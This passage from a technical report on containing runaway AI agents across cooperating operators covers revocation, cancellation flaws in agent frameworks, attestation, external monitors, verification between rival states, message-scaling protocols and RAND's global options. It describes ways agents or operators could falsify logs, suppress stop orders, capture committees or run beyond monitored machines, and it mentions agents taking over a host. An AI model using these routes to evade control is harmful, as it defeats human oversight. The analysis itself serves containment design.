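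The monitor is reliable only if its records are genuine. Cloud B could return a false receipt from each of its gateways, and because it also hosts the patient records, it could hide any changes the planner kept making. The other operators would have to test for themselves whether the revoked credentials still work. But Hospital group 2 can see directly in its own visit calendar whether the planner's changes still arrive.

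Acknowledging a message too early also makes a failed revocation harder to repair. In one test, the sender treated an acknowledged revocation as delivered and stopped holding it, so the receiver couldn't recover it later by asking for pending messages. A sender should therefore keep each stop order pending until it has receipts from the gateways.

### A common format for revocation requests

Operators would also need a common way to ask one another for a revocation. Parecki (2026), in *Global Token Revocation*, proposes one for OAuth, a widely used system in which a server issues tokens that let software act for a user. A security team or another company sends that server one signed request, which identifies a user, for example by email address. The server must then

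- cancel the user's refresh tokens, which software exchanges for new access tokens;
- if possible, cancel the access tokens already in use; and
- make the user log in again before it issues any more.

A server that accepts the request replies with a standard code, 204, which means that revocation has begun. The server does not have to cancel access tokens, because some are self-contained, and services can check these without contacting the server that issued them. Removing such a token from the server's records would not stop those services from accepting it. A runaway agent could therefore keep using a self-contained token until it expired, even after the partner that requested the revocation had received a success code.

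The server may send a second message once it has cancelled all the tokens, but this is optional too. Liu and colleagues point out that the second message concerns the issuer and does not require receipts from gateways. Their experiments used a related standard for security messages, so they did not test Parecki's proposal.

The proposal also identifies users instead of agents. If the booking agent works with a nurse's tokens, revoking them should log the nurse out of every device, and any other agent working for the nurse could lose access too. Giving each agent its own identity would avoid this. An attacker who could send revocation requests could lock out many people at once, so Parecki recommends that each sender's credential permit only revocation, and only for that sender's own users.

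Parecki's draft expired in August 2026 and has no formal standing at the Internet Engineering Task Force. Operators could still adopt its request format, but they would have to require the second message and add receipts from their gateways.

### What a cancel command stops

An operator can apply a stop order honestly and still wrongly believe its agents have stopped, because the software that runs them may report a cancellation before an agent's last action has finished. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six widely used agent frameworks for this problem. The tests used small programs without a language model, so only the framework's behaviour could affect the outcome.

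All six frameworks let an action take effect after reporting that the run was cancelled. In the five Python frameworks, this happened when a tool was running in a separate thread, a part of the program that runs alongside the rest. Cancelling the run stopped the agent's main program but not the thread. Three of the five did stop tools written so that Python could interrupt them. LangGraph.js, the JavaScript version of LangGraph, did not stop even a tool written in the equivalent way.

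Time limits gave more varied results.

| Framework | What happened when a tool exceeded its time limit |
|---|---|
| LangGraph, LangGraph.js and Microsoft Agent Framework | The action took effect after the program had reported a time-out |
| CrewAI | The program reported the time-out only after the action had taken effect |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | The action did not take effect |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | It stopped tools that it could interrupt, and did not allow a time limit on the others |

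The OpenAI kit rejects a time limit it can't enforce. This seems the safest of these choices, because developers learn about the problem before they rely on the limit. Khan notes that a late action of this kind usually affects only one operation per tool.

Five of the frameworks let a developer require a person's approval before a sensitive action, but this pause can fail too. If the agent requested approval for one action and started another in the same step, the second took effect while the person was still deciding. Khan tested four language models on tasks chosen to provoke this, and an action took effect during the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. The rate ranged from none of 300 runs for a DeepSeek model to 133 of 300 for GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model.

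These rates don't show how common the problem is in ordinary use. On a separate customer-service benchmark, no model combined a sensitive action with a harmless one in any of 71 relevant steps, although GPT-4o sometimes combined two sensitive ones. The mechanism is more reliable evidence than the rate, because the framework let the action through every time a model produced the risky combination in the 1,200 runs.

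Cancelling work at another company is even less certain. Zhan and colleagues report that Google's A2A protocol has a command to cancel a single task but none to cancel all tasks. The receiving system attempts the cancellation, but success is not guaranteed, according to A2A's documentation. An A2A reply of "cancelled" is therefore weak evidence that the work has ended.

Khan's remedy is SoundGate, a separate program that must approve every outside action. After a cancellation it rejects any action from the cancelled run, and after a refusal it rejects the action that the person refused. In a repeat of the 1,200 runs, it let none of the actions through during the pause. In a separate test, it added about a millisecond to each change. Like the fences in Zhu and Wang's protocol, it works only if agents have no route around it. Another operator should give more weight to SoundGate's log than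 to the framework's own report, because SoundGate controls the point where actions leave the system, but an operator that owns both can falsify either record.

### Remote attestation

An operator can support its report with attestation, a signed statement from a machine's hardware about the software on that machine. Suppose Cloud A has agreed to run its agents under a supervisor program that carries out valid stop orders. Hospital group 2 can check remotely that Cloud A is using the agreed program:

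1. **Measurement.** When the machine starts, each piece of software calculates a hash of the next before running it. A protected chip combines these hashes into one value. If r is the value so far and m the hash of the next piece, the new value is H(r ‖ m), where H is the hash function and ‖ means that the two are joined. A change to any piece, or to their order, produces a different final value.
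2. **Fresh challenge.** Hospital group 2 sends the machine a random number that it has never used before, so that Cloud A can't reuse an old statement.
3. **Signature.** The chip signs the final value together with the random number. The signing key never leaves the chip, and the manufacturer's certificate confirms that the key belongs to a genuine one.
4. **Comparison.** Hospital group 2 checks the certificate, the signature and the random number. It then compares the signed value with the one it expects, which it has calculated from its own copy of the agreed software.

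If everything matches, a genuine chip has recorded that the machine loaded the agreed software when it started. Although the signature is recent, the measurement dates from startup, which may have been weeks ago, so it doesn't show whether an agent has since found a flaw in the supervisor and taken control of it.

The measurement also doesn't show which agents are running. To show that, the supervisor would have to list its running agents and the stop orders it has applied, and the signed statement would have to include a hash of that list. Hospital group 2 would then have good evidence that the supervisor had applied the order, provided the supervisor was still working as designed. The group would still have no evidence about queued jobs at other services or copies on other machines. For example, Cloud A could answer every challenge from an approved machine while the planner ran on another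 one.

The group has to trust whoever wrote the supervisor and whoever sets the expected value. Every software update changes that value, so operators that don't keep their lists current will reject honest machines or continue to accept old versions with known flaws. As with a chip that enforces stop orders, the group also has to trust the manufacturer and anyone who can enter the building. Researchers with physical access have defeated the protections of some hardware of this kind. Attestation is therefore more useful for detecting a remote intruder's changes to an honest operator's software than for checking an operator willing to tamper with its own machines.

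### Monitors outside the host

An agent that takes control of its host may be able to falsify the host's reports, but a monitor on separate hardware is harder for it to reach. Nvidia launched such a monitor, Sentry, on 28 September 2026. IT Brew describes it as hardware-level protection that aims to monitor agents and quarantine any that go outside their boundaries. Nvidia also announced its Open Agent Safety Platform that day. According to Blycha and colleagues, the platform confines each agent to a sandbox and can use separate hardware to quarantine one that tries to leave.

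Nvidia's BlueField-4 processor illustrates what a monitor outside the host can observe. Nvidia says it puts these processors in every computing and storage system of its Vera Rubin platform. The product note *vera bluefield 4 stx* lists three security tools that run on them. One intercepts the host's file traffic and another intercepts its network traffic, and either can block what breaks a rule. The third inspects the host's memory and reports to an outside security system, which must decide how to respond.

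When agents took over a host machine at OpenAI in July, a monitor like this, if it had worked, could have let the company cut that machine off without relying on any software the agents controlled. But any quarantine speed that Nvidia states is a vendor's claim until somebody independent has tested it. A useful test would include an agent trying to avoid detection, and it would measure the time from the agent's first forbidden action rather than from the alarm, so that the result includes the time the monitor takes to detect the action.

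For other operators, a separate monitor has the same weakness as any other log, because Cloud B would own it, configure it and choose which machines have it. Attestation could show them what software the monitor runs, if its hardware supports this. However, some chips encrypt an agent's memory so that even the machine's owner can't read it, and a monitor outside the host may not be able to read it either.

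### Verification between rivals

Rival states can't rely on a shared manufacturer, since each may suspect that the other has influenced the chips. They also have more to hide than companies that run a service together. In research on verifying AI agreements, the prover is the party that has to show its compliance, and the verifier is the party that checks it.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (Harack, Trager and colleagues), proposes a check that reveals little except its result. For each computation, the prover's data centre produces a cryptographic commitment, a short code that fixes the data, program and settings without revealing them, so the prover can't substitute different ones later. The check takes place in a neutral data centre that both sides build, maintain and secure together. The prover supplies the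 real data in encrypted form, the neutral centre confirms that the data match the commitment, and agreed programs test whether the computation followed the rules. The verifier can also add secret tests of its own.

The report describes two ways to produce the commitments. One uses protections already built into some AI chips, so it depends on those chips being sound. The other uses new hardware in the data centre's network to record all the traffic. This hardware could be simpler than an AI chip, so both sides could inspect it or make it together. Harack and colleagues think it might take only months to develop and install, but they say the cost and difficulty of doing this at large scale remain unknown.

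*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, extends the network approach and avoids moving the data. Devices called network taps copy everything that enters or leaves a group of AI machines, and send a hash of each portion to both sides. The prover keeps the original data. Later, the verifier selects some of the hashes at random, and the prover must enter the matching data into a sealed checking room on its own site. Each side has a computer in the room that rebuilds the original requests, repeats the AI computation, and tests the result against the agreed rules. The computers release a verdict only if they agree.

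| | Neutral data centre | Low-trust draft |
|---|---|---|
| Where the check takes place | A centre that both sides run | The prover's own site |
| What the verifier learns | Commitments and test results | Hashes and a short verdict |
| What the prover learns | The result, but not the verifier's secret tests | Everything that the verifier's devices send out, and the verdict |
| What stays private | The prover's models, code and data, though they leave its site in encrypted form | The prover's models, code and data, none of which leave its site |
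| Hardware that both sides must trust | Protected AI chips or jointly inspected network devices, and the neutral centre | Simple optical parts that both can inspect |

The draft's safeguards protect both sides. The prover recalculates every hash to confirm that the taps aren't sending out secrets. It also passes the signals through its own equipment, which removes any hidden pattern in their timing or light. The verifier receives a copy of the result and can confirm that the prover hasn't changed it. A rigged device can still leak one bit through a deliberate failure, so the two sides would have to agree in advance how many failures to tolerate before they investigate.

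To check that a dangerous model has stopped, the verifier could choose records from after its shutdown deadline. Any record of the model running would show a breach, and a missing or mismatched record would count as a failed check. A random sample can be enough. If one record in a thousand came from the forbidden model, 3,000 independent random checks would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one such record (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95).

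The draft assumes that a cheating state wants to avoid being caught. Let d be the chance of detection, C the loss from being caught and G the expected gain from cheating. The state has no reason to cheat when d × C > G. If the loss would be 20 times the gain, cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of detection exceeds 5%. This reasoning works less well in an emergency, when a state may value a few more days with a powerful model above anything it could lose later. It doesn't apply to an AI system that has escaped its operator's control and has nothing to lose by being discovered.

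Technical faults weaken deterrence too. A hash may fail to match because of a faulty memory chip, so a state that has cheated can blame the equipment. If the other side treats every mismatch as cheating, false accusations could end the agreement. The draft calls for a procedure, agreed in advance, for deciding whether a mismatch came from error or malice, but does not supply one.

Both designs check computations after they have run, so neither would show within minutes that a dangerous system had stopped. Harack and colleagues think that data-centre rules in general are unverifiable today but would be verifiable after five years of serious effort. They say only "maybe" about whether that effort would make verification possible for detecting and responding to AI emergencies, the purpose closest to containment.

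### Why somebody still has to visit

Both designs need physical inspection because a network tap records only the cable it is attached to. A prover could run a second cable around the tap or use a hidden radio link. The low-trust draft therefore requires continuous monitoring of the building's perimeter, the people who enter, the devices they touch and the cabling of the taps. Sensors would check for suspicious radio signals and sound. Inspectors would also examine randomly chosen parts, sometimes in a laboratory. Because inspectors could smuggle out secrets, the prover may ask for teams of people from different backgrounds who watch one another.

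Inspectors can't do the same for complex chips. According to the draft, nuclear arms-control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival states could both trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple devices. The draft therefore relies on optical fibres and one-way links that inspectors can check, and lets each side bring its own computer. Harack and colleagues also assume that both sides inspect all the hardware involved and then monitor it continuously, even where the chips have built-in protections.

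Inspectors visit only the sites they know about, so a state could pass every check at its declared data centres and run the forbidden model at an undeclared one. Harack and colleagues suggest looking for such sites with satellite images, intelligence work and information about power supplies. These methods are more likely to find a large data centre than a small one, and some consumer graphics processors are nearly as powerful as specialised AI chips. The search could give reasonable confidence that no other copy was running if the model needs thousands of chips, but very little for an agent small enough to run on a few ordinary computers.

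The seven home-care operators could use parts of these designs at lower cost. For example, an independent company could look after a tap on the connection between Cloud B and the hospitals, and inspect the Cloud B machines that run agents. But nobody can guard 100,000 devices in patients' homes. The device maker could request an attestation from each one, but its partners would have to accept that some devices were offline and that a few owners might have tampered with theirs.

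## What happens as nodes are added

Suppose the home-care service grows from seven operators to 1,000, each still counting as one node. Adding nodes instead of enlarging existing ones is called horizontal scaling. It affects how many messages each decision takes, how long it takes for the last honest node to act, how much damage one compromised node can do, and what share of the relevant machines the group covers. Engineers have good ways to limit the number of messages, but increasing coverage is much harder because the machines that matter most may belong to people who never join.

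### Messages per decision

In an all-to-all round, every node sends a message to every other node, so n nodes send n(n − 1) messages. PBFT has two steps of roughly this kind, which add up to 2n(n − 1) messages per decision when the primary's proposal is included.

*HotStuff* (Yin, Malkhi and colleagues, 2018) describes a protocol in which nodes send their votes only to a leader, which combines them into one certificate and sends it back to all the nodes. *HotStuff-1* (2024), which presents a faster variant, counts seven one-way steps between the leader and the other nodes in the original protocol. With n nodes, that makes about 7(n − 1) messages. The counts below leave out the client's request and the replies to it.

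| Nodes | One all-to-all round | PBFT decision | HotStuff decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 42 | 84 | 42 |
| 100 | 9,900 | 19,800 | 693 |
| 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,998,000 | 6,993 |

The gap widens when a leader fails. Yin and colleagues calculate that the number of signatures nodes send while replacing a leader grows as n³ in PBFT but only as n in HotStuff. Going from seven nodes to 1,000 would multiply that number by almost three million in PBFT and by about 143 in HotStuff.

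HotStuff is slower in return, taking nine message delays per decision, including the request and the reply, compared with five in PBFT. HotStuff-1 reduces this to five by letting nodes carry out a request before the decision is final, though they may then have to undo it. This is acceptable for a halt, which a node can easily lift, but it is a bad way to handle a resume order, because an agent that restarts early can do damage before the node halts it again.

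Counting messages also hides how much work the leader does. Hu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Leopard*, point out that a leader has to send every request to all the other nodes. If its connection carries C bits a second and a request is s bits long, the group can handle at most

C / (s(n − 1))

requests a second. With a connection of one gigabit a second and requests of 128 bytes, that is about 163,000 requests a second for seven nodes, 9,900 for 100 and 980 for 1,000. The leader's certificates can grow too. The HotStuff-1 prototype avoids threshold signatures because they take too much computation, and its leader sends a list of n − f ordinary signatures instead. For 1,000 nodes, that means 667 signatures in each certificate.

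In Hu and colleagues' own protocol, the other nodes distribute the requests and the leader only sends out a list of them. With 600 nodes it still handled about 100,000 requests a second, and with 300 it handled five times as many as HotStuff. But this design lets a faulty node send its requests to only a few nodes, leaving the rest unable to vote on them. Hu and colleagues add an extra round of voting to prevent this.

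These limits matter for a busy service such as SAGA's registry. Laws and colleagues found that its fully replicated version already runs at about 1% of normal throughput. The limits matter much less for stop orders, which are small and rare. If an order with three signatures takes up a kilobyte and all 1,000 nodes send it to one another, each node sends and receives about one megabyte, which operators could easily handle in an emergency. With 100,000 home devices, each would send and receive about 100 megabytes, and operators would need another method.

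### How gossip reaches the last node

Gossip is the usual alternative. In each round, every node that has the order sends it to one other node, chosen at random. While few nodes have the order, the number that have it roughly doubles each round, so reaching most of the group takes about log₂ n rounds. After that, most messages go to nodes that already have it. Each remaining node has a chance of about 1/e of being missed in a round, so reaching the rest takes about another ln n rounds. *Randomized Rumor Spreading Revisited (Long Version)* (2023) gives the expected total as log₂ n + ln n, give or take a constant.

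The order would take about 17 rounds to reach 1,000 nodes and 28 to reach 100,000. At 0.2 seconds a round, it would reach 100,000 nodes in under six seconds. Faulty nodes that receive the order but do not forward it slow it down only moderately. If 20% of 1,000 nodes do this, a similar calculation gives about 20 rounds instead of 17.

No more than 1,000 nodes can send in any round, so 17 rounds take at most 17,000 messages. *Asymptotically Optimal Randomized Rumor Spreading* (2010) describes variants in which nodes without the news also ask others at random for it. The number of messages then grows as n log log n instead of n log n.

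With gossip, delivery is probable but not guaranteed. *Formal Model-Driven Analysis of Resilience of GossipSub to Attacks from Misbehaving Peers* (2022) notes that only flooding, in which nodes send a message along every path, guarantees delivery whenever some path is free of attackers. An attacker may also surround an honest node with false identities, called Sybils, and pass nothing on to it.

GossipSub is a protocol for blockchains that tries to resist such attacks. Each node sends messages directly to a limited set of neighbours and tells some other nodes which messages it has, so that they can ask for any they missed. Each node also scores its neighbours on their behaviour and gradually drops the bad ones. In *GossipSub* (2020), Vyzovitis, Napora and colleagues tested the protocol on more than 5,000 virtual machines, with up to 40 Sybil connections for each honest one, and report that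 it withstood every attack they chose to test. They worked at Protocol Labs, the company behind one of the blockchains that adopted it.

One attack on the list is especially worrying for containment. The Sybils pass on everything except one victim's messages, and they earn good scores for the traffic they deliver, so scoring may not expose them. Stop orders are even easier to suppress, since a node could relay all routine traffic for a year and then drop a single stop order. Operators could test for this by sending real stop orders for dummy agents at random times and checking where the orders arrive. They could also use GossipSub's optional fixed connections, over which a node forwards every valid message regardless of scores.

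No method of delivery reaches a node that is switched off. If each node is offline 1% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all seven are reachable at a given moment is 93%. For 1,000 nodes it is about 0.004%. At that size at least one node is practically always offline, so the time until the last honest node stops depends on the longest lease, not on the speed of gossip.

### Letting a committee decide

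Gossip spreads an existing order, but nodes may still need to check that the sender has not sent them different versions. In *Scalable Byzantine Reliable Broadcast*, Guerraoui, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2019) replace Bracha's large quorums with random samples of nodes. Each node asks its sample which version of the message they received, and accepts a version only if enough of them report it. A further round of sampling makes it very likely that either every honest node accepts the message or none does. The number of messages each node handles grows with the logarithm of the group's size. Guerraoui and colleagues calculate that the chance of failure can be as low as 10⁻¹⁶ for groups of several thousand nodes.

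For decisions such as resume orders, a group can pick a committee at random. Its members run the agreement protocol among themselves and sign the result, and the other nodes only check the signatures. An all-to-all round in a committee of 100 takes 9,900 messages, whether the whole group has 1,000 nodes or 100,000.

The danger is an unlucky draw. Under the 3f + 1 rule, a committee of ten tolerates three faulty members, so four can break it. If F of N nodes are faulty, the chance that a committee of c members contains at least t faulty ones is

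P = Σ C(F, k) × C(N − F, c − k) / C(N, c), summed from k = t to c

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a.

| Committee drawn from 1,000 nodes | Faulty members that break it | Chance if 20% of all nodes are faulty | Chance if 30% are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 members | 4 | 12% | 35% |
| 100 members | 34 | 0.037% | 21% |

If 20% of nodes are faulty, a committee of 100 breaks in about one draw in 2,700. A group that drew a new committee every day would have about a 13% chance of drawing at least one that breaks within a year. The risk rises quickly as the faulty share approaches a third, and a flaw shared by many operators could suddenly raise the share to that level.

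The random number used for the draw also has to come from a process that no single operator controls. If Cloud B could secretly repeat the draw until it liked the result, it would need about eight attempts on average to break a committee of ten and 2,700 to break one of 100. A computer can make that many attempts in a moment.

Even an honest draw fails against an attacker who can see the list of members and then choose which to corrupt. The calculation assumes that the faulty nodes were faulty before the draw. Breaking a group of 1,000 takes 334 faulty nodes, but if a committee of 100 decides for the group, 34 are enough, or 3.4% of all the nodes. For a committee of ten, four are enough. Guerraoui and colleagues similarly assume, for their samples, that the attacker's nodes are fixed at the start and that the attacker does not learn which honest nodes are communicating with one another.

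Committee members are harder to target if their names stay secret until they have signed and each committee is used only once. With a cryptographic lottery, members can learn privately that they have been chosen and prove it later. This secrecy protects a decision that takes seconds, but it is less useful for a resume order that members spend days investigating, because they have to ask other operators for evidence, which reveals that they were chosen.

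The group also has to draw committee members by operator, not by machine. Suppose it drew ten members from a single pool containing the device maker's 100,000 home devices and one machine from each of the other six operators. All ten would be home devices more than 99.9% of the time, and whoever held the device maker's key would control the committee.

### Smaller groups and a level above them

As operators are added, it becomes almost certain that at least one is compromised. If each operator independently has a 5% chance of being compromised, the chance that at least one is compromised is 30% with seven operators and over 99% with 100. A larger group can outvote more faulty members, provided they do not all fail for the same reason. But it has to assume that a compromised member is always present and limit what that member can access.

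One option is to divide the nodes into groups. Suppose 1,000 operators form 100 regional groups of ten. An all-to-all round within one group takes 90 messages, and a region can stop a local agent without waiting for other regions. A compromised operator can vote only in its own region. The hybrid version of SAGA limits damage in the same way, but SAGA's original plan for growth divides only the database, so one central set of controllers still makes every access decision.

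A smaller group tolerates fewer faults. If 20% of the 1,000 operators are faulty and spread at random, about 12 of the 100 groups will contain four or more faulty members, enough to break a group of ten. With ten groups of 100, the chance that even one group breaks is about 0.4%. Hu and colleagues make the same point about shards, the parts of a divided blockchain, which they say still need hundreds or even thousands of nodes each. Real operators join regional groups by geography rather than at random, so a security flaw at a regional supplier could make many members of the same group faulty.

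Some agents will work across regions, so the groups need a way to stop them together. One option is an upper level with a representative from each group. Suppose each group requires f + 1 signatures for a stop, or four of ten, and the upper level requires 34 of its 100 representatives. An attacker who controlled four operators in each of 34 groups could then halt the whole service. That takes 136 operators, compared with 334 if all 1,000 signed directly. A false restart would take seven operators in each of 67 groups, or 469 instead of 667.

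The upper level can also block a genuine stop order. Hu and colleagues warn that in Kauri, a protocol that sends messages down a tree, a faulty node can withhold them from every node below it. Suppose one node passes a stop order to ten others, each of those passes it to ten more, and those 100 pass it to the remaining 889. A faulty node just below the top cuts off about 100 others. If 20% of the relays are faulty, only 64% of the nodes at the bottom receive the order, because each depends on two honest relays in a row (0.8 × 0.8).

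A tree is therefore best as a fast first route, with gossip between branches as a second. The upper level's powers also need limits. It could be allowed to order a stop across all the regions but not to lift a stop that a region ordered for itself. Whoever captured the upper level could still interrupt the service but could not restart an agent that a region considers dangerous.

### Revocation lists small enough for every device

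Home devices can't follow every decision made by 1,000 operators, but they need to know which credentials to refuse. Web browsers have a similar problem. A website proves its identity with a certificate, and browsers should reject a certificate that its issuer has revoked.

Larisch, Choffnes and colleagues (2017) designed CRLite to send every browser a compact record of all revoked certificates. The record starts with a filter, a small data structure that matches every revoked certificate but also some valid ones. A second filter records those false matches, a third corrects the second, and so on until no errors remain. This works because public logs list the certificates in use, so the server that builds the filters can test them all. The original version needed a first download of 10 megabytes and daily updates averaging 580 kilobytes.

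Schanck (2025), in *Clubcards for the WebPKI*, made the record smaller with a new data structure, the clubcard. In late 2024 the web had more than 900 million valid certificates and more than 8 million revoked ones. Schanck fitted the status of all of them into 6.7 megabytes, or less than seven bits per revocation. Updates every six hours averaged 26.8 kilobytes. Mozilla now uses the system in Firefox.

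At that size, updating 100,000 home devices four times a day would take about 11 gigabytes a day, an average of one megabit a second across all the devices. Most homes would not notice their share. So the volume of data is no reason to leave small devices out of a revocation scheme, even one with millions of revoked credentials.

Six hours is far too slow for an emergency, though. Operators would still have to send urgent stop orders separately and use the list to find devices that had missed one. The method also requires a complete register of valid credentials. Web certificates have one, but credentials that agents issue to other agents may not.

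### Machines outside the group

Every method so far works only on nodes that take part. Liu and colleagues state in their work on revocation that when their monitor reports a revocation as complete, the verdict covers only the registered gateways. They measured the monitor's overhead with up to 1,024 gateways. Registering more gateways is mostly an engineering problem, but the monitor can't discover an unregistered one.

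High coverage can still leave a large risk. Suppose 10,000 operators have machines that could run a certain agent, and each operator outside the group has a 1% chance of hosting a runaway copy.

| Share of operators in the group | Operators outside | Chance that at least one hosts a copy |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 500 | 99% |
| 99% | 100 | 63% |
| 99.9% | 10 | 10% |

Even this is optimistic, because it assumes outsiders are typical. Operators who intend to ignore stop orders have the least reason to join, so the last 1% may be more dangerous than the rest. Recruiting more hospitals would not change that. New members help most when they control something outsiders need, such as cloud accounts, payment services or network links, because they can isolate machines they can't halt.

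Models with public weights are even harder to contain, because anyone who has downloaded the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) can run the model on private hardware. The AI laboratory in the example can refuse queries to its own servers, but it could not withdraw a file that thousands of people had already copied. Members could still refuse credentials and connections to an agent built on such a model, but they could do little about one that used only its owner's computers and accounts with companies outside the group.

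Training is also spreading over more sites. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, explain that governing AI through its hardware has been convenient because the largest training runs took place in single huge clusters, which are easy to detect. Newer methods cut the communication between processors by a factor of 1,000 or more. Companies can use them to combine data centres, and volunteers can use them to pool their machines, as they did to train the 10-billion-parameter model INTELLECT-1.

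Kryś and colleagues see a greater risk that developers will split a large job into pieces small enough to escape notice, and conclude that checks on who is renting computing power become more important. They also raise the possibility of AI systems that nobody could shut down, but call it speculative. The volunteer projects still relied on a central coordinator, so there was somewhere to send a stop order. Among other questions, Kryś and colleagues leave open how small a site can be and still contribute usefully.

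### RAND's assessment of global options

If an AI system had spread beyond any group's reach, a government might consider measures that affect every machine, whether or not its owner belonged to a group. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), written for the US research organisation RAND, examines three such measures that the United States might carry out alone and at short notice. Vermeer considers an extreme scenario in which an AI system is spreading worldwide and poses an imminent, catastrophic threat. He describes the analysis as preliminary and deliberately leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre.

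| Option | How it would work | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic pulse | Nuclear explosions at high altitude damage electronics on the ground | Buildings shield equipment, power grids would suffer, and other nuclear states might retaliate |
| Internet shutdown | Authorities disable traffic routing, the address system or major physical connections | Control is spread over many organisations and countries, and many alternative routes exist |
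| Specialised AI tools | Programs spread from machine to machine, taking up computing power or deleting the rogue system | Nobody has built them, and they might themselves escape control |

Under the first option, one explosion would produce a strong pulse over roughly 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the Earth's land would take about 150 explosions, with pauses between them for the atmosphere to recover. Data centres might survive because of how they are built, while the people trying to respond might lose electricity.

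An internet shutdown is less practical than it first looks. The address system, which turns names into numerical addresses, depends on 13 root servers run by 12 organisations, nine of them based in the United States. If those servers were shut down, most lookups would still work for about a day because other servers keep copies of the records, and an AI system could use numerical addresses without looking anything up. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and important groups of undersea cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but satellites and private cables would remain.

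Vermeer adds that a shutdown would only contain the system, and people would then have to coordinate its removal without the internet. A shutdown would also interfere with containment methods that operators might already have, because stop orders and lease renewals travel over the network being shut down. Agents at members that used short leases would halt within minutes, including the healthy ones. A rogue copy on a private machine would keep running because it needs no lease.

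Vermeer finds the AI tools relatively more promising, but they are highly speculative. A program meant to hunt a rogue system might need so much independence that people could not be sure of controlling it. Restrictions that kept it safe might also make it too weak to defeat the rogue system, though its owners could give it whole data centres.

Vermeer concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable, and that preventing such a crisis therefore matters most. But the assessment favours coordination that partners agree on beforehand, which would allow fast local, regional and national responses in place of one global measure. Those partners would also need to identify whose system they were facing. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercises, participants playing senior US officials responded to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and attribution emerged as a key need in shaping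 the international response. More members can help with this, because each can recognise its own credentials among an agent's files, as Hugging Face did in July.
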